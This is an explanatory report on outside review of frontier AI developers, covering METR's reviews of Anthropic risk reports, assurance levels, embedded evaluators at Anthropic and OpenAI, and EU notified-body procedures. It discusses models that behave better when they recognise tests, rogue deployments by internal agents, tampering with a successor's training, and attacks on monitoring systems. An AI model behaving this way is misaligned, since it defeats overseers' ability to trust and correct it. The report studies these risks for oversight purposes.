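### A conclusion METR accepted and an argument it did not

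METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. The grades in the updated review show where these two judgements differ.

| Claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
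| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| There is very little risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model will cause a catastrophe by automating research | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if every AI developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

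METR was uncertain about the inference from "the model can't fully automate research" to "the risk is low". One gap is the assumption that a model's ability at AI research gives early warning of its abilities in other fields. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an argument for it. Anthropic could, for example, compare the model with human experts in several fields, or run trials to measure how much it helps people in each. METR didn't investigate the point deeply because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

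The other gap is that research could speed up dramatically before AI automates all of it. METR described a case in which this happens while people still choose the overall direction and AI does the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results. The model in this case never meets a definition of full automation, so a developer that checks only for full automation could miss the point at which the danger begins.

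METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible account of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would likely have disagreed.

The review found no critical issues, but METR's scale measures how far a flaw changes its view of the conclusion, and METR already had other reasons to accept that conclusion. Without those reasons, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information and, if the answers fell short, called some of the same flaws critical. A survey with the same flaws could therefore get a worse grade when the model is new and outsiders know less about it.

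Months of public use are a fair test of whether customers can automate their research with Opus 4.6, but they are weaker evidence about research inside Anthropic, where staff may have better tools and outsiders wouldn't see the effect. METR's measurements cover software tasks, which are only part of a researcher's job. METR's conclusion about Opus 4.6 is probably still right, but neither kind of outside evidence would reliably detect a speed-up that began inside the company.

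METR suggested that Anthropic watch for this more directly by tracking its spending on inputs to AI research and its algorithmic efficiency (the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance). These figures could change before employees notice that a model has become a substitute for a colleague.

The distinction between low risk and a correct tier decision came up again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

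### Reviews of sabotage and misalignment

Anthropic and METR first tried this kind of review in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) argued that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. The report was practice for duties that Anthropic might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Anthropic published it with an internal review by two of its researchers and an external review by METR.

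Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed that the sabotage risk was low and made recommendations. The same month, METR published an account of narrower work for OpenAI. The account describes the changes METR recommended to the safety experiments for the gpt-oss models and how OpenAI followed up.

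The next review, in March 2026, covered Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6. METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and Anthropic answered its questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version dated 11 February. METR wrote a second review for a revised version dated 3 March and told readers to use the original, as it did again in May.

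METR again accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning how likely the tests were to catch a real problem. METR thought Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised a test. It also knew of some mild misbehaviour the assessment hadn't caught, and suspected there might be more.

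A simple calculation shows why sensitivity matters so much. Let q be the chance, before any testing, that a model has a serious hidden problem, and let m be the chance that the tests miss such a problem. If a model without the problem always passes, then after a clean result the chance that the problem exists is:

qm / (qm + 1 − q)

Suppose q is 10%. If the tests miss one problem in five, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If they miss four in five, the chance falls only to about 8%, so the tests provide very little reassurance. These numbers are illustrative, and no one knows the true value of m for a model that can recognise tests. This is why METR recommended that Anthropic investigate test recognition and hidden misaligned reasoning in more depth.

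METR said it would have been less confident in its March verdict if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities. An evaluator who reviews a case before release doesn't have such a record.

By August, Anthropic had listed test recognition among the limitations of its misalignment argument, noting that its models might recognize tests more often than the company believed. It also included Claude's assessment of the argument. A model's comments may help find gaps in the reasoning, but they are hardly independent when the argument is about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

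METR's review of that chapter, published on 20 October 2026, drew on less evidence than its predecessors. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as "relatively lightweight". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer thezvi wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

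A review of this kind can test whether one claim follows from another, but it can't check a summary against its source, as METR did in May when it compared Anthropic's summary of the survey with the questionnaire. If Anthropic had misreported a result in the internal version of its August report, Jurkovic and colleagues would have had nothing to check it against.

Chemical and biological risks need reviewers with different expertise. METR did not examine the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February report. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has piloted a review of Anthropic's case in this area. Its account describes how an outside assessor could see all the non-public data behind a risk decision, get answers to follow-up questions, and then publish its conclusions.

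This kind of review would be useful for a decision such as Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the highly specialised expertise needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. That conclusion relied heavily on the judgement of a few experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. As with the staff survey, a reader would want to see the exact questions and the individual answers. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of its non-public evidence on these risks when it released the model.

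### When the developer supplies the evidence

METR knew about the missing survey answer because Anthropic told it. If Anthropic had written that all five employees had changed their answers, METR would have had no document to contradict it. After the 2025 pilot, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of the company's statements in good faith. It said its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

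A developer could manipulate a review without lying outright. It could survey employees it expects to give convenient answers, leave an awkward experiment out of the supplementary material or answer a reviewer's question too narrowly. Comparing documents can expose a contradiction, such as the missing "modest", but not a fact that the developer leaves out of all of them. Anthropic doesn't appear to have done any of this in the May review, and it disclosed a fact that made its report look worse.

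METR could have checked more if it had received the 16 original responses and the follow-up messages, and had spoken privately with the five employees. This would have made the survey harder to misreport, but it would not have revealed whether Anthropic had run another survey with a less convenient result.

A reviewer who works through a developer's claims can also end up accepting the developer's choice of which risks to discuss. METR partly avoided this in May by pointing out that research could accelerate without full automation, but that scenario was close to the one Anthropic had written about. A danger the developer never thought of might not come up at all. METR has therefore said that outsiders should also make their own assessments, which may start from different threats.

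Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes beyond what the science can support.

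Anthropic's numbered claims answer part of this complaint, because a reviewer can see which statement each piece of evidence should support, but the measurements are still missing. Cotra's objection weakens METR's grades for agreement more than its grades for rigour. A reviewer doesn't need any advance in the science of AI risk to see that an answer of "under 50%" can't establish a very low risk. METR gave its best judgement on whether the risk from Opus 4.6 really was very low, which is the kind of question for which Cotra says there are no settled methods.

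## Company-wide audits and evaluators working inside the developer

A reviewer who reads only what a developer sends can't tell what the developer left out. Some assessors therefore want to examine the whole company, including its security, management and incident handling. Others want to work inside it as embedded evaluators, with a desk, a company laptop and a way to find evidence that the developer didn't select for them. Developers began to try both approaches in 2026.

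### Why one model is too narrow a subject

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. By then the developer's staff may have used it for some time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise during this internal use. For example, a misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo adds that the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final model could have caught it.

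A tier decision also depends on facts about the company that testing the model can't establish. OpenAI limits Astra's strongest cyber tools to vetted users, but this only helps while nobody steals the weights, because a thief could run the model without OpenAI's filters. Monitoring only helps if it covers the places where staff use the model and someone responds to the alarms.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about the part it covered and wrong about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

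- The auditor examines the main product, while a riskier internal or customised version goes unexamined.
- The developer changes a filter, a tool or a system prompt after the audit, so the findings no longer describe what is running.
- Each part is safe alone but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when software chains many of its actions together.
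- The public interface is secure, but the systems that store the weights are not. Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

To avoid these errors, they want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of a company's computing use can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. Knowing who wrote a document, and under what incentives, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

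The argument is persuasive, though several of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably do some of this work. A company-wide audit is also much harder to finish than a model test, as the paper acknowledges.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

A company audit could mean three weeks of tests and interviews, or permanent inspection. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit supports.

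| Level | Scope and duration | Typical access, each level adding to the last | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and the decisions about it; a few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, filters on or off, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies or safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; differences between documents and practice; any concealment |
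| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices; months at least | Partial view of model internals, unredacted safety arguments, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Negligence, selective use of favourable tests, basic security failures | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Potentially everything the company does; several years | Full view of all models, all relevant staff, internal safety communications, detailed records of computing use | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
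| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for instance by rerunning a sample of the company's tests and checking that customers get the same model the auditor examined. The auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system or decision, and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the audited party is well funded and determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that verifying a safety agreement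 between the United States and China might require AAL-4.

They recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group could, for example, include any company that had a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommend research and pilots for AAL-3 and AAL-4, but don't yet say who should have to meet those levels.

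They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford any of these. Qualified auditors may be harder to find, since there are few experts and many of them own shares in the companies.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest level, although the review was unusually thorough for its time.

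They also want an audit's conclusions to expire. The auditor would state which model version and safety settings a finding depends on, and the certification would lapse or drop a level if the developer materially changed either. Nobody has yet agreed how big a change must be to count as material. This is a serious gap for a tier decision, because a developer may alter a model's filters or tools soon after release.

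The AALs are easy to confuse with the access levels AL1 to AL3 proposed by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. The AALs describe how much confidence an audit's result deserves, while AL1 to AL3 describe what an evaluator can access. Levels with the same number don't match either, since an AAL-1 auditor already sees the probability of each output word, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL2.

### METR's pilot across four companies

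METR tried a company-level assessment on four developers at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the period from 16 February to 16 March and concerns the AI agents that these companies used internally. The process ran as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought.
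2. Each company supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR used a questionnaire for this pilot.
3. METR ran its own evaluations and combined the results with the companies' information and public evidence.
4. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public details METR could disclose.
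5. METR wrote a single public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, but they had no right to approve the report.

METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly could have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

Unlike the usual test of a new model, METR's process wasn't tied to a release and used the same questions for several companies. Because of the timing, METR could cover models that the public might never use. It tentatively plans to repeat the process in late 2026.

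But METR let any company leave silently until that company had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. The four that stayed may have had less to hide than others, or may just have been more cooperative. METR also tried not to invite safety comparisons between the companies, so the public report is of limited help in judging a particular developer's tier decision. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the pilot had some of the breadth of an AAL-2 audit but relied heavily on what the companies chose to tell METR, as an AAL-1 audit does.

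METR has also sent people into companies for narrower jobs. It lists two exercises, published in March and October 2026, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor internal AI agents, first at Anthropic and then at OpenAI. A METR employee did the Anthropic exercise, and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, joined METR for the OpenAI exercise. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times, which suggests that a very small team can find real problems if it has a specific target.

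### Anthropic's pledge and its three access tiers

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment during training as well as in finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

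Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. The stated aim is to narrow the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what evaluators know. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which Reuters described the same day.

Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrowly scoped investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information, and those in the third get access similar to an employee's. Evaluators in both of these tiers can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions.

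METR is in the third tier. Its team of six received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team is kept separate even from other METR researchers who work with Anthropic, and they can't see its work.

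Three kinds of information remain off limits, and each exclusion could matter:

- Customer data. This protects users' privacy, but METR may find it harder to check how well Anthropic detects misuse by real customers.
- Legally privileged information. If lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident, some of the frankest accounts of what went wrong may be privileged.
- Model architecture, meaning the design of the model. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. But the design can affect risk, for instance if it lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

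Architecture details are normally excluded, but Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic therefore decides when METR's need is great enough.

Even with these exclusions, an embedded team should be able to find most of what METR lacked when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 staff survey. It could also see how the company made a tier decision, including any disagreement that didn't reach the published report.

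It is too early to say how well this works. METR's lightweight review of Anthropic's August misalignment chapter appeared five days after the announcement and did not test the new access.

### What OpenAI has done since September

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, two months after Altman's pledge. It had signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

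| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI during training, tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | For the training stage: selected models and training data, saved versions from training, monitoring systems, records of flagged behaviour, some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
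| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, with raw chain of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety arguments |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, which is much more access than an API key for a week. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed to a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

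Goodfire's work is harder to count as a check on OpenAI because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the work is mostly "supplementation".

The programme doesn't match the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to employee-level access. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

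Contact with employees is also restricted. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under those conditions, an employee with a concern about a tier decision may well keep quiet.

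OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord commits its signatories to independent assessment of their safety controls, and thezvi finds it plausible that OpenAI has met that commitment, though Altman's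 pledge went further.

The limits on scope probably matter more for tier decisions than the lack of Slack access. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Transluce could find that the alignment tests are excellent without learning what the Safety Advisory Group thought of them. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions. That would come closer to examining a tier decision than anything in the current programme.

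Transluce has arranged to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If it disagrees with a refusal, it must first raise it with its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to OpenAI's executives and a board committee. If that isn't enough, it can also raise its concerns with the committee directly. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. A published list of refusals would let readers draw that inference too.

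### Whether six people are enough

People most often compare embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic makes the same comparison but admits that it is imperfect. In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell, who works on AI security at Suzu Labs, used the comparison to criticize Anthropic. He argued that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners who draw on decades of experience, whereas METR has six people. Evaluators with employee-level access also have as much to read as an employee does, and a team that is designing its own evaluations at the same time will leave some of it unreviewed.

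The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident supports him. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers said the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers, and one said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. The METR team at Anthropic has far more time, but it has to cover the whole company. AI agents may help it read more, but someone still has to check their work.

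A small team can learn a lot if it chooses what to examine, and that freedom can matter more than the team's size. As an invented example, suppose a company has 1,000 safety records and 10 of them reveal a serious problem. A team that reads 60 at random has about a 46% chance of finding at least one of the 10. Now suppose 8 of the 10 are among the company's 200 incident reports, and the team suspects that problems will appear there. If it reads 60 of those reports instead, its chance rises to about 95%. Both figures assume that the team recognises a problem when it sees one.

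Evaluators' freedom to choose what to investigate is limited by their access. At Anthropic, METR's access to internal systems should allow it to follow a lead from one team's records to another's, except in the three excluded categories. At OpenAI, METR can choose freely only within one training run, so good judgement about where to look won't help if the worst problem is in a different run or in how managers responded to a warning.

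Earlier reviewers saw far less than the embedded team does. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had only piloted informal procedures with developers and had no formal commitments to access. For the 2025 sabotage review, METR (2025) relied on internal materials that Anthropic shared, written answers and interviews with key employees. In each case the company knew what METR was looking at because the company had supplied it. The embedded team doesn't need to ask for every document, so Anthropic would find it much harder to hide an awkward result.

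This reply shows that the arrangement is an improvement, but not that it is enough. SE Gyges argues that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its examiners. Ending the arrangement after such a public pledge would damage Anthropic's reputation, which may deter it from doing so, but less strongly than a legal duty would.

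Six people can probably check the main claims behind a particular tier decision well, but they can't vouch for a whole frontier developer. For an audit at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues envisage a lead auditor working with many subcontractors over several years. The size of METR's team is no reason to doubt a problem it reports at Anthropic, but if it reports none, readers will need to know which parts of the company the team examined and which it did not.

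## How notified bodies examine high-risk AI systems

EU law gives notified bodies a right to see documents, data and sometimes the model itself, whereas METR can look inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. For certain systems, the law also bars the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) from the EU market without a notified body's certificate. But few kinds of high-risk system need a notified body's assessment, and the rules requiring it don't apply until December 2027.

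These rules are in the EU AI Act of 2024. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the regulation's text.

### When a provider needs a notified body

The provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 43 determines who checks this. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, reprints Article 43 in a guide for providers, though the omnibus has since replaced the article's paragraph on products.

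| High-risk system | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric system whose provider has not fully applied them, or for which none exist | A notified body |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions | The same two rules apply, but a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body |
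| Other listed uses, such as education, employment, critical infrastructure and justice | The provider |
| AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law requires |

These biometric systems identify people at a distance, sort them by physical or behavioural traits, or infer their emotions. A system that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone's face unlock, doesn't count as remote identification.

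A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Where standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications", which have much the same effect. A provider of a biometric system that applies either in full can skip assessment by a notified body.

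Most of the other listed uses never involve a notified body. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and verifies that it developed the software as documented. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, note that nobody outside the company then audits the quality system over time, as a notified body would. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of certifiers, so they may be inclined to favour certification. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to these uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

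AI in regulated products goes through the assessment procedure in the product's own law. AESIA's guide uses a smart insulin pump as an example. The notified body that examines the pump as a medical device would also check its AI against the AI Act.

Jacobs and colleagues found a gap in this arrangement, because some product laws let a notified body examine a sample of the product without auditing the company's quality system. This may work for a pressure valve, but an AI system can change after the examination or behave unpredictably, so an assessor also needs to know how the company detects and handles changes. The Commission's omnibus proposal added the quality audit but deleted the AI Act's provisions on data access and testing, which Jacobs and colleagues warned would create the opposite gap. The adopted text includes both the audit and the provisions on data access and testing.

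An AI component in a product counts as high-risk only if the law governing that product requires an outside assessment. Most custom-made medical devices don't need one, even when a similar mass-produced device would, so the high-risk rules don't cover their AI components. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design. The omnibus also removed machinery from the group of products that follow Article 43. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery law, and these will apply by 2 August 2028.

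The omnibus also makes the EU's AI Office generally responsible for any outside conformity assessment when a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model. The Office must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can withdraw the delegation immediately if the body does the job badly.

### The tier decision that no notified body checks

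All of this applies only if the provider accepts that its system is high-risk. Article 6 lets a provider decide that a system whose use is on the Act's high-risk list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This can apply when a system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

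Suppose a company sells a tool that checks whether job applications are complete. Whether the tool is high-risk depends on how customers use it, which the company may not know or may prefer not to investigate. The company might call the check a narrow procedural task, and it could well be right. But if recruiters never open the applications it marks as incomplete, the tool effectively rejects people.

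A provider that decides its system is not high-risk has to document its reasoning before it sells the system and enter the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the assessment, but the provider doesn't send it to a notified body. The procedure for checking high-risk systems therefore doesn't cover this decision, and a provider that decides wrongly also skips nearly all the high-risk requirements.

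The omnibus made these decisions a little harder for outsiders to question. To reduce paperwork, it removed the requirement that the database entry briefly summarize the provider's grounds for treating the system as not high-risk. The entry must still state which exemption the provider claims, such as that the system performs a narrow procedural task.

Market surveillance authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. They would usually do so after the system is in use, and they need a reason to investigate. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026. These should make a bad argument for a classification easier to spot once an authority has asked to see it.

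### The procedure in Annex VII

A notified body that examines a system under the AI Act's own procedure follows the steps in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. The provider chooses the body and submits two applications, one for its quality management system and one for the technical documentation of the particular AI system. In each, the provider declares in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body, which prevents it from applying to several at once and using whichever approves first.

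The quality management system is the set of procedures a provider uses to design, test and monitor its AI systems. In its application, the provider describes these procedures and lists every AI system they cover. The notified body checks whether the procedures meet Article 17 of the Act, which covers matters such as data management, testing, incident reporting and accountability, and sends the provider its decision with reasons. If the provider wants to change the approved procedures, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether the changed procedures still comply or need a new assessment.

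Next, the body examines the technical documentation, which includes the system's design, the origin of its training data, its known risks, and its test reports. The people responsible for the tests must sign and date the reports. Smaller companies may use a simplified form of the documentation, which the omnibus requires notified bodies to accept.

The body can go beyond the documents, but each further kind of access has its own condition.

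| What the notified body can use | When |
|---|---|
| Training, validation and testing data, with "full access" | Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires |
| Further evidence, or further tests by the provider | When it needs them to assess the system properly |
| Tests of its own | When the provider's tests don't satisfy it |
| The trained model and its relevant parameters | When it needs them, has exhausted all other reasonable means without success, and has given reasons |
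| The premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems | For its assessments under the surveillance rules |

"Full access" to data is a strong right by the standards of frontier AI. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues reserve even a breakdown of the training data for their highest access level. A notified body can use the training data to see what a system had a chance to learn, and the testing data to see which situations the provider tried. But it still has to argue that the data is relevant, and it may have to examine the data remotely.

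If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, the Act requires the body to carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate", rather than record its doubts and approve the system anyway. This comes close to requiring the body to resolve its doubts as well as to test. The words "as appropriate" leave room for minimal testing, but a body that issues a certificate despite unresolved doubts would have difficulty justifying it later.

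A notified body can get access to the model only after showing that documents, data and outside tests weren't enough, and EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies. This order makes sense for many biometric systems, because an assessor can measure how often a system misidentifies people without seeing its parameters. It works less well for a hidden weakness, such as a backdoor that makes the system ignore anyone wearing a particular badge. Ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor, so the body would have little reason to call those tests insufficient.

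If the system complies, the body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. Otherwise, the body must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the training data is the problem, the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data, and the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

### After the certificate

Under Article 44, a certificate for a listed use such as biometrics lasts up to four years, and one for AI in a regulated product lasts up to five years. The notified body can renew it after another assessment. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The provider can appeal the body's decision.

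If one notified body refuses a certificate, the provider may apply to another. To make this harder to exploit, the Act requires each body to tell the others about certificates it has refused, suspended or withdrawn. The second body will probably know about the refusal, but it may reach a different conclusion.

The certificate covers the system as the body examined it. If a provider plans a change that could affect compliance, it must tell the body, which either approves the change through a supplement to the certificate or requires a new assessment. Some systems continue to learn after release, and the provider can describe the expected changes in advance. If the body accepted those changes in the original assessment, they don't count as a substantial modification. The provider then doesn't need a new certificate for every update, but the body has to judge a range of future behaviour that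 it can't yet test.

The notified body also audits the quality management system periodically and may retest certified systems during these audits. Annex VII doesn't specify how often the audits must happen or whether any must be unannounced.

A market surveillance authority can temporarily allow a system onto the market without a certificate for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, while the assessment continues. In an urgent case, police can start using a system and request permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system immediately and discard the results.

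### A face-recognition system, from application to decision

Suppose a company wants to sell cameras that recognise gamblers who have asked casinos to keep them out. The system compares each visitor's face with a watchlist of 500 people. It is high-risk because it identifies people at a distance. No harmonised standard is available for it, so the company needs a notified body to assess it.

The company submits its quality procedures and technical documentation. The notified body approves the procedures after checking, among other things, how the company records complaints from people the system misidentified. It then reads the test reports. According to these reports, the system wrongly matches a visitor to someone on the watchlist once in every million comparisons and made no such errors for women over 60.

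A casino with 2,000 visitors a day would make a million comparisons, so the stated rate means about one wrongful alert a day. This may be acceptable if staff handle alerts carefully. Under the Act, a casino may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The notified body checks that the software supports this.

The testing data, which the notified body has a right to see, are too limited to establish the company's claim about older women. The company tested only 40 women over 60, with 500 comparisons each, and found no false matches in the 20,000 comparisons. The same formula that applies to failed exploit attempts gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3/20,000, or 150 per million, so the true rate could be 150 times the one the company claims. Even this bound is too low, because 500 comparisons of one woman's face aren't fully independent.

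The body asks for a larger test, so the company runs one with 6,000 women over 60 and reports three false matches in three million comparisons, or one per million. But the company used well-lit portraits, while casino cameras film from the ceiling, so the body isn't satisfied. It runs its own test on images from ceiling cameras and finds 30 false matches in three million comparisons.

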